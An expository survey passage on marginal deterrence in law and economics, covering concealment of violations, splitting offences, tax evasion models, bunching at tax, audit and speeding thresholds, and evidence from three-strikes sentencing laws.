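Jensen and colleagues reach the same distinction with a different model, in which the members of a group commit a crime together in each period, choose how serious to make it, and can each inform on the others in exchange for a lower penalty. If the fine rises by the same amount at every level of seriousness, staying in the group becomes less attractive, and the members have to hide better to stop one another from informing. Detection then becomes less likely, which makes a more serious crime profitable. If the fine instead rises more steeply with seriousness while its level stays the same, the crime becomes less serious. The perverse effect of a higher fine is weaker when offenders keep their gains after detection, because a more serious crime then also makes informing more tempting. In that case, a general increase in the fine tends to make the crime more serious only if the chance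 of detection is fairly low. For cartels, it does so only where the authorities run a leniency programme.

Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, find that heavier punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can hide, whereas better legal alternatives reduce both crime and hiding. In the worked example, if legal work pays an extra 2 for each unit of violation the agent gives up, the violation under the linear penalty falls from 5.65 to 4.56, and hiding effort falls from 1.73 to 1.52 because there is less to hide.

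Hiding methods also improve with investment, which a fixed cost c leaves out. Baha (2022), in *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud*, models a fraudster who can privately develop a technology that makes fraud undetectable and an inspector who can pay for research to catch up. High fines for detectable fraud, or heavy monitoring of it, push the fraudster towards developing the technology. The resulting arms race can lead to more fraud on average than a milder policy would.

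### Penalizing the cover-up

One remedy is to punish hiding too, as laws against perjury and obstruction of justice do, but Sanchirico objects that a penalty for covering up gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up. The rapper Lil' Kim, for example, lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then lied at her perjury trial about having lied. For penalties alone to discourage hiding at every level, each layer of concealment would need a heavier penalty than the layer beneath it. No court could reliably tell the layers apart, and offenders would have good reason to blur them. Sanchirico still finds that such penalties help to deter the original offence, because they add to the burden of getting away with it.

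The alternative is to make hiding less effective. Investigators can, for example, reward employees who secretly keep copies of documents that their bosses have ordered them to shred. Sanchirico warns that merely making hiding harder can backfire, because offenders may respond by trying harder. This happens in the example if hiding methods become half as effective under the threshold fine of 40, which is equivalent to doubling c to 8. The agent then spends 7.3 on hiding, up from 6.4. The total cost of crossing the threshold rises from 10.4 to 15.3, just short of the 16 that would keep the agent at 2, so waste increases and the violation does not shrink. A slightly larger loss of effectiveness would have eliminated the hiding and most of the violation.

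Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, compare punishing avoidance afterwards with regulating or taxing it beforehand. They find that regulation in advance, where it is feasible, does reduce the incentive to hide. A tax on radar detectors, for example, doesn't depend on catching the driver, so it creates no new offence for the driver to conceal. But it needs a product to tax, and much hiding consists of things people say or don't write down.

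Malik also points to screening, or treating offenders differently according to what they gain. In the ideal case Sanchirico describes, a court could see each offender's gain and would punish only those whose gain was smaller than the harm they caused. The rest would face no penalty, so they would have no reason to hide the violation. But offenders would then start hiding evidence about their gains.

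### Splitting one violation into several

Splitting a violation is another way to escape a convex penalty. Under 2x², dividing a total violation X into n equal parts reduces the combined fine from 2X² to 2X²/n. For example, three violations of 2 incur a total fine of 24, compared with 72 for one violation of 6. An agent that could split freely and without limit could bring the penalty as close to zero as it liked. Splitting creates more chances of getting caught, but the expected total fine still falls because the fine for each part is much smaller. If each violation has a one-half chance of being caught, the expected total in this example falls from 36 to 12.

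Splitting a violation normally has a cost, such as extra trips or paperwork. Suppose each piece costs 1 to arrange and the authority still catches half of them. The best piece size is then 1, at which the agent pays 1 in expected fines and 1 in arrangement costs per piece. The total cost is therefore 2 per unit of violation, however large the violation gets, so splitting turns the convex penalty into a fairly weak linear one. The agent in the worked example would commit five violations of 1 instead of one violation of 3.

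Cash deposits are the standard real example, although their schedule has a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 who wants to avoid attention can make three deposits of $9,000 on different days. Crossing the threshold raises the chance of scrutiny, not the penalty, but the agent responds to p multiplied by f, so a jump in either creates the same incentive. Banks must add together the deposits they know one person has made in a single day, which removes the easiest form of splitting. Since 1986 it has also been a crime, called structuring, to divide up transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. This penalizes the hiding, but it has the difficulty Sanchirico describes, because a depositor who knows about the offence has a reason to vary the amounts and use several banks.

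Adding small violations together and penalizing the total stops offenders from splitting up a large violation only if the authority can tell that the pieces belong together. If it can't, a convex schedule may deter no better than a linear one with the same penalty for small violations, and could do worse.

### Tax evasion and the base of the fine

In tax evasion, hiding income is itself the violation. A taxpayer who leaves income off a return saves the tax on it but risks a fine if audited. In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the model that economists still start from. Their taxpayer dislikes risk and decides how much income to report, knowing the tax rate, the chance of an audit and the penalty. Risk aversion can lead the taxpayer to hide only part of their income. The gain and the fine are both proportional to the unreported income, so a risk-neutral taxpayer would hide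 either all of it or none.

In the model, the effect of a higher tax rate on evasion depends on what the fine is proportional to. Allingham and Sandmo made it proportional to the unreported income. Suppose a taxpayer hides $10,000 when the tax rate is 30%, and an audit would make them pay half the hidden amount, including the tax due. Without an audit, the taxpayer is $3,000 better off than an honest one. With an audit, they pay $5,000 and are $2,000 worse off. If the tax rate rises to 40%, the gain becomes $4,000 and the loss only $1,000, so evasion is a better bet. But the higher tax also leaves the taxpayer poorer, and poorer people may be less willing to gamble, so the overall effect could go either way.

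Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that the effect of a higher tax rate on evasion changes if the fine is proportional to the evaded tax. Suppose an audited taxpayer must pay double the tax on the hidden income. At a 30% rate, hiding $10,000 gains the taxpayer $3,000 without an audit and loses $3,000 with one. At 40%, the possible gain and loss both rise to $4,000, while the odds of an audit stay the same. The taxpayer can bring them back to $3,000 by hiding only $7,500. If being poorer also makes the taxpayer more cautious, the amount hidden falls further. Higher tax rates then reduce evasion, a conclusion that other economists have criticized as counterintuitive.

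The choice of base matters for tax policy as well. Richter and Boadway (2005), in *Trading Off Tax Distortion and Tax Evasion*, add evasion to a model in which the state can tax income, which people can hide, and a good whose sales it can observe. Evasion doesn't change the best tax structure under Yitzhaki's fine, but under Allingham and Sandmo's it is efficient to tax the observable good as well as income. Both fines are linear in the income hidden, so a penalty's shape isn't enough to predict how people will respond to it. Their response also depends on whether the fine rises in step with the gain from the violation.

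### What a violator will pay to come forward

A self-report discount gives violators an alternative to hiding. As in the earlier example of the $99 settlement, a charge just below the expected fine leads violators to report themselves, with almost no loss of deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that such a charge also makes enforcement cheaper.

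The saving comes from not inspecting those who report. Suppose the $1,000 fine and 10% chance of detection from that example apply to 1,000 companies, 200 of which gain enough from a violation to commit it anyway. Without self-reporting, the authority makes 100 inspections. If it offers the $99 charge, the 200 violators come forward, and inspecting 10% of the other 800 takes 80 inspections. People who dislike risk also benefit, because a certain charge replaces a gamble. All 80 inspected companies are innocent, but the authority has to keep inspecting them, since the violators report only because of the threat of inspection.

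When hiding is cheap, violators will report themselves only for a lower charge. In the threshold case, an agent who can't hide expects to lose 20 and will report for any charge below that. At c = 4, hiding cuts the expected cost of staying silent to about 10.4, so the charge has to be below that instead. The authority still does better than it would without the offer, because the silent agent spends 6.4 on hiding and pays an average fine of only 4, while the one who reports pays up to 10.4 and spends nothing on hiding. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) identifies this saving as an advantage of self-reporting that earlier work had missed, and finds that it sometimes lets the government deter offences with less enforcement.

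Once the agent has hidden the violation, it cannot recover the 6.4, and the remaining expected fine is only 4. An offer made then has to be below 4 to bring the agent forward. An authority that wants reports therefore needs to announce its discount before people offend, and they have to believe it.

Violators also differ in how well they hide. Under the same fine of 40, staying silent costs an expert hider with c = 1 about 4, and a clumsy one with c = 10 about 17. If the authority can't tell them apart, a charge of 10 for reporting gets only the clumsy hider to report. A charge just under 4 gets both to report, but it is so lenient on clumsy hiders that it weakens deterrence for them. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, finds that the best scheme aims to get reports only from violators with a high enough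 risk of being caught, so the most skilled hiders stay silent.

The shape of the reporting charge can restore some marginal deterrence. Suppose the authority in the threshold case charges 6 for reporting a violation of up to 4, and 10.4 for reporting anything larger. An agent who stops at 4 and reports it nets 26, slightly more than the 25.6 from going to 6. But the agent would do even better by going to 6 and reporting only 4.

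Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in the working-paper version of their article, deal with such partial confessions by having the authority continue to inspect people who have reported something. Suppose the maximum penalty is 100, and people who report a violation are charged 10 for a small one and 40 for a large one. To make lying unprofitable for someone who has committed the large violation, the authority has to inspect 40% of those who report nothing and 33% of those who report the small violation. It doesn't have to inspect those who report the large violation, because they have nothing worse to hide. Sanchirico notes that if a confession instead stops or slows the investigation, violators can disclose a small violation to hide a large one. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation of why companies' disclosures to the US Environmental Protection Agency have been disproportionately minor.

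## Field data on tax, audit and speeding thresholds

In the worked example, a threshold penalty produced a spike of violations at the line and an empty stretch above it. There are enough tax returns and speed readings to check whether people behave this way. Most of the research is about taxes, but a tax bill that jumps at a certain income gives people much the same reason to stop short as a fine that jumps at a certain speed. The main difference is that a taxpayer who reports an income above the line is certain to owe the higher tax, while a speeding driver pays only if there is a camera.

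### Kinks, notches and dominated regions

A kink is a point where the rate changes. Suppose a tax takes 10% of income up to $50,000 and 20% of anything above that. Someone who earns $50,001 pays 20 cents on the last dollar. A penalty whose rate per unit rises at certain points also has kinks, and is a convex penalty made of straight pieces. A notch is a point where the total bill jumps, as it does with a threshold penalty. If anyone earning more than $50,000 owed 20% of their whole income, the 50,001st dollar would raise the bill from $5,000 to just over $10,000.

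People who earn just above a notch take home less than they would at the threshold. Suppose a tax takes 10% of earnings, plus a flat $1,800 from everyone who earns more than $50,000. A person who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but one who earns $51,000 keeps only $44,100. Take-home pay returns to $45,000 when earnings reach $52,000. Economists call the range between $50,000 and $52,000 the dominated region, because anyone in it could have more money and more free time by earning less. Its width is the jump in tax divided by the share of each extra dollar the taxpayer keeps, here $1,800/0.9 = $2,000.

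The dominated region should be empty whatever people's tastes are, so anyone there must be making a mistake or facing some obstacle. Speeding fines don't create a dominated region in this strict sense, because a driver in enough of a hurry may find an extra 2 km/h worth a higher fine.

### How a bunching study works

Nobody can observe the incomes that people would have reported without the notch, so researchers have to estimate them. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, extended an earlier method for kinks to do this. They sorted tax returns into narrow income bands and counted the returns in each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the notch, and used the curve to estimate how many returns those bands would have contained without it.

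Suppose the $1,800 charge leads to these counts:

| Income band | Expected returns | Actual returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49,000–50,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 | +1,800 |
| $50,000–51,000 | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| $51,000–52,000 | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| $52,000–53,000 | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| $53,000–54,000 | 1,000 | 750 | −250 |
| $54,000–55,000 | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| $55,000–56,000 | 1,000 | 850 | −150 |
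| $56,000–57,000 | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| $57,000–58,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

There are 1,800 extra returns below the line, 1.8 times the number in a normal band, and the same number are missing above it. But 60% of the expected returns are still in the dominated region. If 60% of people higher up are also stuck, the spike contains only 40% of those who would gain by moving. Without the obstacles, it would contain 1,800/0.4 = 4,500 returns, as many as there would normally be between $50,000 and $54,500. The average taxpayer would therefore be willing to report up to $4,500 less to avoid the charge.

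Kleven and Waseem treat this kind of estimate as a minimum, because people further above the line gain less from moving and are more likely to stay where they are. For a maximum, they find the point where the actual number of returns rises back to the expected number. In the example that is $57,000, so the most responsive taxpayers move down by $7,000. A kink has no dominated region, so a small spike there could mean that people barely care about the tax or that they care but can't adjust.

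Economists usually turn the response into an elasticity, the percentage change in income when the share of each dollar that people keep changes by 1%. Let t be the tax rate below the threshold, Δt the increase in the rate, z the income at the threshold and Δz the furthest distance from which people move down to it. At a kink, the elasticity is roughly

(Δz/z) / (Δt/(1 − t)).

At a notch where the rate on all income goes up by Δt, Kleven and Waseem use an approximation that errs on the high side:

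(Δz/z)² / (Δt/(1 − t)).

If the rate rises from 5% to 7.5% and people move down by as much as 8% of their income, the first formula, for a kink, gives an elasticity of about 3, and the second, for a notch, gives about 0.24. A notch can therefore move people that far even if they are not very sensitive to tax rates, whereas a kink could do so only if they were extraordinarily sensitive.

### Income tax in the United States and Pakistan

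The US Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment to low earners that grows with their earnings up to a point, called a kink, and then stays flat for a while. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, compared the distribution of incomes on US tax returns with the kinks in the tax schedule. He found clear bunching at the kink where the credit stops growing, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where people start to owe income tax, and none at any other kink.

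The contrast with employees is the main evidence on whether people misreported their income or changed how much they worked. Employers report wages to the tax authority, while self-employed people largely report their own income, and Saez shows that a simple model of evasion can account for the pattern. Below the kink, reporting more income brings a bigger credit, so people may have invented earnings as well as hidden them. The comparison isn't conclusive because self-employed people also have more control over how much they work.

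Pakistan's income tax had notches because each bracket's rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income. Kleven and Waseem studied the personal tax returns filed for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. The schedule for self-employed people had thirteen notches. At 300,000 rupees, for example, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, so one more rupee of income added about 7,500 rupees of tax. The dominated region, where people kept less after tax than if they had earned exactly 300,000 rupees, was roughly 8,000 rupees wide.

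Thresholds tend to be round numbers, and so do the incomes that people report. Almost 60% of self-employed people in Pakistan reported their income in whole thousands of rupees. To avoid mistaking this habit for a response to tax, Kleven and Waseem analysed the rest separately. For the full group, they measured how strongly returns pile up at round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000 rupees, and counted only the excess above that level at notches.

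Tax returns spiked below the notches and were scarce above them, and bigger jumps in the rate went with bigger spikes. Among self-employed people who didn't round their reported incomes, the excess was 1.6 to 4.4 times the normal height of the distribution, but 50% to 80% of those expected in the dominated regions were still there. Among wage earners, the excess was only 0.5 to 0.8 times the normal height, and about 90% stayed in the dominated region. These figures imply that if everyone who stood to gain had moved, the spikes would have been two to five times as large for the self-employed and ten times as large for wage earners.

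People seem to stay largely because they don't know or don't understand the rule. Kleven and Waseem found that people who had filed returns before were less likely to stay, while people who had made the mistake before were more likely to repeat it.

The elasticities were small, mostly between 0.05 and 0.3 for the self-employed, although the same people would have changed their reported earnings by 5% to 15% at most notches if nothing had held them back. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, the published version of the study, Kleven and Waseem (2013) regard this as the basic inefficiency of notches, which cause large distortions even among people who respond only weakly to ordinary tax rates.

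For wage earners, Kleven and Waseem could partly separate real changes from misreporting. Taxable income includes side earnings and deductions that employees report themselves, whereas employers report wages. The spike in wages was about two-thirds the size of the spike in taxable income. If employers report honestly, most of the response was a real change in work or pay. No outside record exists for most self-employed income, so the figures for that group combine real changes with false reports.

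Another Pakistani rule gave people a reason to relabel income. Anyone who got at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it. Many people reported a share just below 50%, and far fewer than expected reported a share just above. Some also clustered at exactly 50%, where the higher rates applied. Kleven and Waseem suggest that these people either split their income evenly because they lacked proper records or tried to avoid the higher rates but slightly misunderstood the rule.

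In 2008, the government gave wage earners an alternative schedule that in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. The spikes at the old notches disappeared, except for a small one at 500,000 rupees, where a separate rule about who had to file a return still applied. This is good evidence that the notches had caused the spikes. The new kinks produced little or no bunching, even though marginal tax rates at some of them rose to as much as 60%. Confusion may explain some of this weak response, because about 20% of the people who should have used the new schedule calculated their tax under the old one.

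### Audits and what companies report

A threshold can also change the chance of detection, p, instead of the bill. Spain's Large Taxpayers' Unit monitors companies with more than €6 million in revenue. These companies face more frequent audits and must supply more information, according to Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez in *The Efficiency Costs of Tax Enforcement* (2012). In *Under the Radar* (2018), they found that companies bunch just below the €6 million line. A company that pays its taxes in full would gain little from staying below it, beyond avoiding some paperwork.

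The two economists compared sectors to see what the companies were avoiding, and found more bunching where transactions leave more of a paper trail. Auditors can catch evasion more easily when they can check a tax return against invoices and customers' records, so the pattern suggests that companies were trying to keep evasion from being detected. The pattern alone doesn't show whether they kept reported revenue under €6 million by turning customers away or by leaving sales off the books.

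Pakistan's corporate tax allows a sharper test. A company pays either a tax on its profits or a much lower tax on its turnover, whichever is larger. In most years from 2006 to 2009, the standard rates were 35% and 0.5%, so companies switched from one tax to the other where profits were 1.43% of turnover. Crossing that point hardly changes the incentive to produce and sell more, but it greatly changes the incentive to exaggerate costs. An invented cost of 100 rupees saves 35 rupees under the profit tax and nothing under the turnover tax.

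Companies bunched heavily at 1.43%. The spike vanished in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax, and moved to 2.86% in 2010, when the tax rate doubled. Real changes in business can't explain a spike of that size, because output would have to fall by about 13% whenever the return from sales fell by 0.1%. Nearly all of the response must therefore have been misreporting. In *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) estimate that taxing turnover instead of profits reduces evasion by up to 60% to 70% of corporate income.

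Thresholds can also hold back real growth. Pakistan raised the revenue at which firms must register for value-added tax from 5 million to 10 million rupees. In *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2024) compared firms that the old threshold had constrained with other firms. They found that the change raised the constrained firms' revenue by about 38% and their costs by about 21%. The increase in costs suggests that many of these firms had been keeping their businesses small, although firms that hide sales often have to hide some of the matching purchases too.

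Monitoring one number more closely may shift misreporting to another. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal documented this in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), a study of companies in Ecuador. The tax authority compared companies' declared revenue with information from other sources and wrote to those that seemed to have declared too little. Companies that amended their returns declared more revenue, and when the letter named a figure, they tended to match it. But they also added 96 cents of costs for every extra dollar of revenue. Costs were harder for the authority to check, so it collected little additional tax.

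Carrillo and colleagues could be fairly sure that this was misreporting because the companies were amending returns for years that had already ended. The companies could no longer change what they had sold or bought, only what they reported. In terms of the hiding model, the letters made it harder to hide revenue but no harder to invent expenses.

### Stepped speeding fines in Germany

Speeding fines in Germany rise in steps at set cutoffs. *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) uses records of 154,970 speeding tickets from stretches of motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. The tickets came from 2005–2006 and from January 2009 to March 2010, and the cameras measured roughly six million vehicles. For each cutoff, the table shows what changes under the fines in force from February 2009 and how many more drivers than expected were at or just below it.

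| Speed over the limit | Rise in the fine | Other changes | Excess at or just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | €63.50 | First penalty point | Positive but imprecise |
| 25 km/h | €10 | More points; a ban for a second such offence within a year | 36% |
| 30 km/h | €40 | None | 42% |
| 40 km/h | €40 | One-month driving ban | None |
| 50 km/h | €80 | More points | None |
| 60 km/h | €200 | Second month of the ban | None |

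These effects are modest compared with those at the Pakistani notches, where the excess among self-employed people was at least 160% of the normal height. The size of the spikes also has little to do with the size of the fine. Drivers clearly bunch where the fine rises by only €10, probably because of the points and the risk of a ban, but not at 40 km/h over the limit, where an immediate ban begins. Traxler and colleagues suggest that people who drive that fast either care a great deal about speed or don't expect to meet a camera.

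The tickets cover only drivers whom the police penalized, and the police usually ignored anyone less than 16 km/h over the limit. For the lower cutoffs, Traxler and colleagues used about 290,000 readings, which never lead to a fine, from traffic monitors on single-lane roads. The excess was 17% at the cutoff 15 km/h over the limit and 5% at the cutoff 10 km/h over, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They found no bunching at the speed limit itself.

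Ignorance of where the steps are doesn't explain the weak response. In a survey of about 1,000 people with driving licences, the most common answer for each of the five cutoffs was correct, and 85% of those who admitted to speeding said they would stay slightly below a cutoff. Respondents were less accurate about the size of the fines, and their estimates in 2013 were closer to the fines in force before February 2009 than to those in force at the time.

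Driving at exactly the right speed is harder than reporting exactly the right income. European rules allow a speedometer to show up to 13% more than the true speed. The police also round the measured speed down, subtract 3% and round down again, so a reading of 140.6 km/h counts as 135. Almost everyone in the survey knew about the deduction, but only about a third could say what it was. The rounding also creates a false spike, because readings of 133 and 134 km/h both count as 129, so Traxler and colleagues had to reconstruct the measured speeds before they could estimate the real spike.

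Beliefs about cameras also matter, since drivers may differ widely on the chance of being caught. Those who expect a camera go up to a cutoff but no faster, while those who don't drive at whatever speed they like, including just above it. A mix of the two groups would produce a small spike at the cutoff with no gap above it, which is what the German data show.

The February 2009 reform raised all fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit. The share of all measured vehicles above that speed then fell from 3.0% to 2.3%. Tickets just below the 20 km/h cutoff became more common, and the excess of tickets at the 25 km/h cutoff fell from 39% to 26%. This fits the theory, since a bigger jump in the fine at 20 km/h over gives drivers who used to stop at 25 a reason to slow down further. However, this is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two periods may have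 contributed.

Traxler and colleagues used the bunching they observed to estimate roughly whether a smooth penalty would work better than steps. A penalty that rose in proportion to the harm from speeding would give better incentives to drivers who paid attention to it, but it might be harder to understand than a few steps. They estimate that the smooth penalty would be an improvement if no more than an additional 12% of drivers stopped paying attention. The figure depends on strong assumptions, including that every attentive driver in the relevant speed range drives exactly at a cutoff speed.

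### An unannounced cutoff near Prague

People can bunch just below a threshold only if they know where it is. In Říčany, a town just outside Prague, the police ticketed only cars travelling at least 14 km/h over the limit and never announced this cutoff. A ticket was almost certain above it, but a driver who knew the rule could have gone 13 km/h over the limit every day without being ticketed.

Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than 1.3 million cars through 26 million trips past the town's cameras, including trips within the limit. Drivers did not bunch below the hidden cutoff. Dušek and Traxler compared cars just above it with cars just below and found that a ticket reduced the share of trips over the speed limit from 30% to 20%, and the chance of another ticket by 70%. Most of the trips that were no longer over the limit were at speeds slightly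 below it. The effect was still there two years later.

Dušek and Traxler explain this by how drivers learn from a ticket. Drivers seem to have concluded that any speeding was risky, so they slowed down too much to discover the cutoff. If a ticket for going 16 km/h over the limit had taught them only that 16 was too much, they would have tried slightly lower speeds and eventually settled just below 14. Repeat offenders, however, slowed down only a little after the first ticket and slowed down again after the second.

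The size of the fine made much less difference. The fine rose from about $40 to about $85 at 23 km/h over the limit, but drivers who received the larger fine did not, on average, slow down significantly more than those who received the smaller one. The larger fine had an additional effect only in conditions that made speeding easy.

The German and Czech studies don't isolate the effect of keeping a threshold secret, because the roads were different and the Czech cameras measured average speed over several hundred metres, which is harder to control than speed at a single point. Still, a secret threshold removes the most obvious reason to bunch just below it, as long as people don't experiment. An agent that made many low-stakes attempts at different speeds would soon find the cutoff.

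### Can a spike measure the size of a response?

Sören Blomquist, Whitney Newey and colleagues argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (2021) that researchers cannot work out how strongly people respond to taxes from the amount of bunching at a kink alone. Suppose 1,800 extra returns pile up at a kink at $50,000. If each $1,000 band above the kink would have held 600 returns without it, the extra returns came from the first $3,000 above the kink. If each band would have held only 300, they came from the first $6,000, and people are twice as responsive.

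The returns above the kink don't show how many people would have earned incomes in that range without it, because people who would have earned more also cut back and fill the range that the others left. The smooth curve in a bunching study therefore rests on the assumption that the missing part of the population resembled the parts around it. That is often reasonable, but without any restriction on the missing part, the same spike is compatible with a wide range of elasticities.

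One reply is that mild restrictions still give useful limits. If the researcher assumes that the number of people in a band must have been between 300 and 600, the response in the example is between $3,000 and $6,000. Estimators that relax the usual assumptions have given robust results for unmarried self-employed people who receive the US credit, but the results for married self-employed recipients still depend on those assumptions.

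Changes in the rules provide better evidence. Blomquist and colleagues show that the elasticity can be recovered from people facing different tax schedules, provided their underlying preferences are the same. The Pakistani reforms come close to this, because returns from years without a threshold show the distribution when there is nothing to avoid. Notches also have an advantage over kinks, since the shortage of returns above a notch shows roughly how far people moved. But when many people don't respond, the shortage fades out gradually and its upper end is hard to locate.

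When a spike disappears or moves along with the threshold, these objections cast little doubt that people are responding to the threshold, but they leave precise claims about the size of the response open to question. The size is even harder to estimate for fines, and Traxler and colleagues decline to calculate an elasticity because they don't know how likely each driver thought they were to be caught.

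People may also respond to a schedule other than the real one. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, studied the US rule that reduces Social Security payments for pensioners who are still working. In 2019, most people below the normal retirement age lost $1 in benefits for every $2 they earned above $17,640. The government later makes up for this with higher monthly benefits. Someone who loses three months of a $1,000 benefit gets about $16.50 more each month after reaching the normal retirement age. Earning just $1 over the threshold brings a small increase in later benefits, so many people would do best to earn slightly more than $17,640.

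Gelber and colleagues studied tax records for everyone born between 1939 and 1954 who had a Social Security number and lived in the US. Nearly all the bunching was just below the earnings threshold. They also found a sudden drop in employment among people whose earlier earnings suggested that they would otherwise have been just above it. Both patterns make sense if some people treat the kink as a notch, believing that crossing the threshold reduces their benefits in proportion to everything they earn. The few Pakistani wage earners who bunched at the new kinks also stayed below them.

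The kink formula greatly overstates how sensitive people who make this mistake are to tax. In the example, it gave 3, while the notch formula gave 0.24. A penalty that only gets steeper at some point could likewise cause these people to stop there, as if the whole penalty jumped.

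## Evidence from changes in sentencing law

Tax and speeding thresholds show whether people stop just short of a jump in the penalty, but not what they do once the penalty has stopped rising. The three-strikes laws that 24 American states passed in the 1990s come closer to testing that. These laws impose very long prison terms on people repeatedly convicted of serious crimes. Someone who already has two such convictions can get almost as long a sentence for a minor crime as for a major one. If marginal deterrence matters, these people should offend less often, but those who still offend should commit graver crimes.

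### How a third strike flattens the schedule

California's 1994 three-strikes law is the harshest and most heavily used law of its kind, according to California Policy Lab's *Three Strikes in California*. A strike is a conviction for a serious or violent felony, such as robbery or the burglary of a home. According to Roodman's *Deterrence Is De Minimis* (2017), a review of research on whether the threat of prison prevents crime, a person with one strike gets double the normal sentence for any new felony. A person with two strikes gets triple the normal sentence or 25 years to life, whichever is longer. Until voters changed the law in 2012, the third felony could be a minor one.

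Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, reports the median sentences of people whom she counts as having two strikes, before and after the law:

| New crime | 1990–1993 | 1994–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.2 years | 26 years |
| Drugs | 2 years | 25 years |
| Burglary | 2 years | 22 years |
| Robbery | 4 years | 21 years |
| Assault | 6.5 years | 23 years |
| Rape | 9 years | 30 years |
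| Murder | 20 years | Life |

Before 1994, someone who committed a robbery instead of a theft could expect nearly three more years in prison. Afterwards, the median sentence for robbery was five years shorter than for theft, though this reversal is probably due to chance in which cases came up. Only rape and murder still carried clearly longer sentences than theft.

For people with one strike, the law instead doubled every sentence. This made the schedule steeper, because it also doubled the difference in years between a short sentence and a long one. The simplest version of the theory therefore predicts a shift towards more serious crimes among people with two strikes but not among people with one.

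### Reoffending in three Californian cities

Iyengar used records of about 17,000 people arrested in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco between 1990 and 1999. People with two strikes differ from people with one in many ways besides the sentence they face, so she compared people who had the same convictions in a different order. On her reading of the law, only a serious or violent felony could be a first strike, but any felony after that counted as another. Someone convicted of burglary and then theft would therefore have two strikes, while someone convicted of theft and then burglary would have one. She measured the difference in behavior between these groups before 1994 and attributed any later change in it to the law.

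About 49% of the sample committed another crime within two years. Iyengar estimates that the law lowered this rate by 9 percentage points for people with one strike and by 14 points for people with two. On average, the new crime was violent for 34% of those who reoffended. The law raised that share by 4 points for people with one strike and by almost 10 points for people with two.

Part of the fall in Californian crime also reflected crime moving to other states. Among people with two strikes who committed another crime, the share who did so outside California rose by about 9 percentage points; the average across the sample was 13%. The most common destinations were Arizona, which had no such law, and Nevada, which had one that Iyengar believed the courts rarely used.

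Violent crime seems to have fallen despite the shift towards violence. If the sample averages are a fair baseline for people with two strikes, the share who reoffended fell from 49% to about 35%, and the share who committed a new violent crime fell from about 17% to 15%. Iyengar's own statewide estimate is that the law deterred 74,000 violent crimes a year, while the shift in severity added 21,000.

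Violent crimes could also have become a larger share of the remaining crimes without anyone switching to a graver one, if the law persuaded thieves to stop but had little effect on robbers. Iyengar concedes that she cannot systematically separate this explanation from switching, but she argues that at least some people did switch. Among reoffenders, robbery became more common as burglary became less common, and the two crimes have the same aim. More of the assaults also came with an additional charge of burglary or theft, which may mean that some burglars had become more willing to use force.

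These details are less reliable than they appear. Iyengar defines violent crime as murder, rape, assault and robbery, so the changes in those four crimes should add up to the overall change of about 10 points, but for people with two strikes they add up to about 22. Her margins of error are also unreliable because they are based on differences between only three counties. The smaller shift among people with one strike is hard to explain with the simple theory, since their penalty schedule had not become flatter when measured in years of prison. Iyengar suggests that each additional year in prison matters less to offenders than the one before, so doubling a long sentence makes it feel less than twice as severe.

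Roodman's more basic objection is that the text of the law counts only serious and violent felonies as strikes, whatever their order. In the example, a theft after a burglary doesn't add a strike, so both people have one strike and face the same sentence for their next felony. If so, Iyengar's main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law. The table does suggest that most of the convicted people in her two-strike group had two strikes, since their median sentences jumped to more than 20 years. But then she is comparing people with different criminal histories, which she had set out to avoid.

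### Homicide across the states

A person with two strikes might also kill to avoid conviction. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, note that people who entered US prisons for murder in 1992 had an average sentence of 23.5 years. A robber who already faces 25 years to life therefore has much the same reason to kill the victim as Bentham's thief had.

Even if robbery and murder carried the same penalty, robbers would have a reason not to kill, because killing usually makes arrest more likely. In 1997 the police solved 66% of murders but only 26% of reported robberies, so the expected penalty for murder would still be more than twice as high. Killing would therefore benefit a robber only in unusual cases, such as when the victim knows him. But murder is so rare that even a few such cases could noticeably raise the number of homicides. Marvell and Moody estimate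 that there are about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so if the law turned one violent crime in a thousand into a killing, homicides would rise by about 17%.

They tested this with annual crime figures for all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. They compared the change in homicides in the 24 states that passed a three-strikes law with the change elsewhere, adjusting for factors such as the age of the population, unemployment and the number of people in prison. Homicides were 10–12% higher than they would have been without the laws, or about 1,400 additional deaths a year across the 24 states. Other crime barely changed, so a general rise in crime cannot explain the result.

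Marvell and Moody also give a long-run increase of 23–29%, which they calculated from how closely each year's homicide rate tends to follow the rates of the previous two years. They could not observe the long run directly because, by the end of 1998, no state's new law had been in force for much more than five years, and most had been in force for less.

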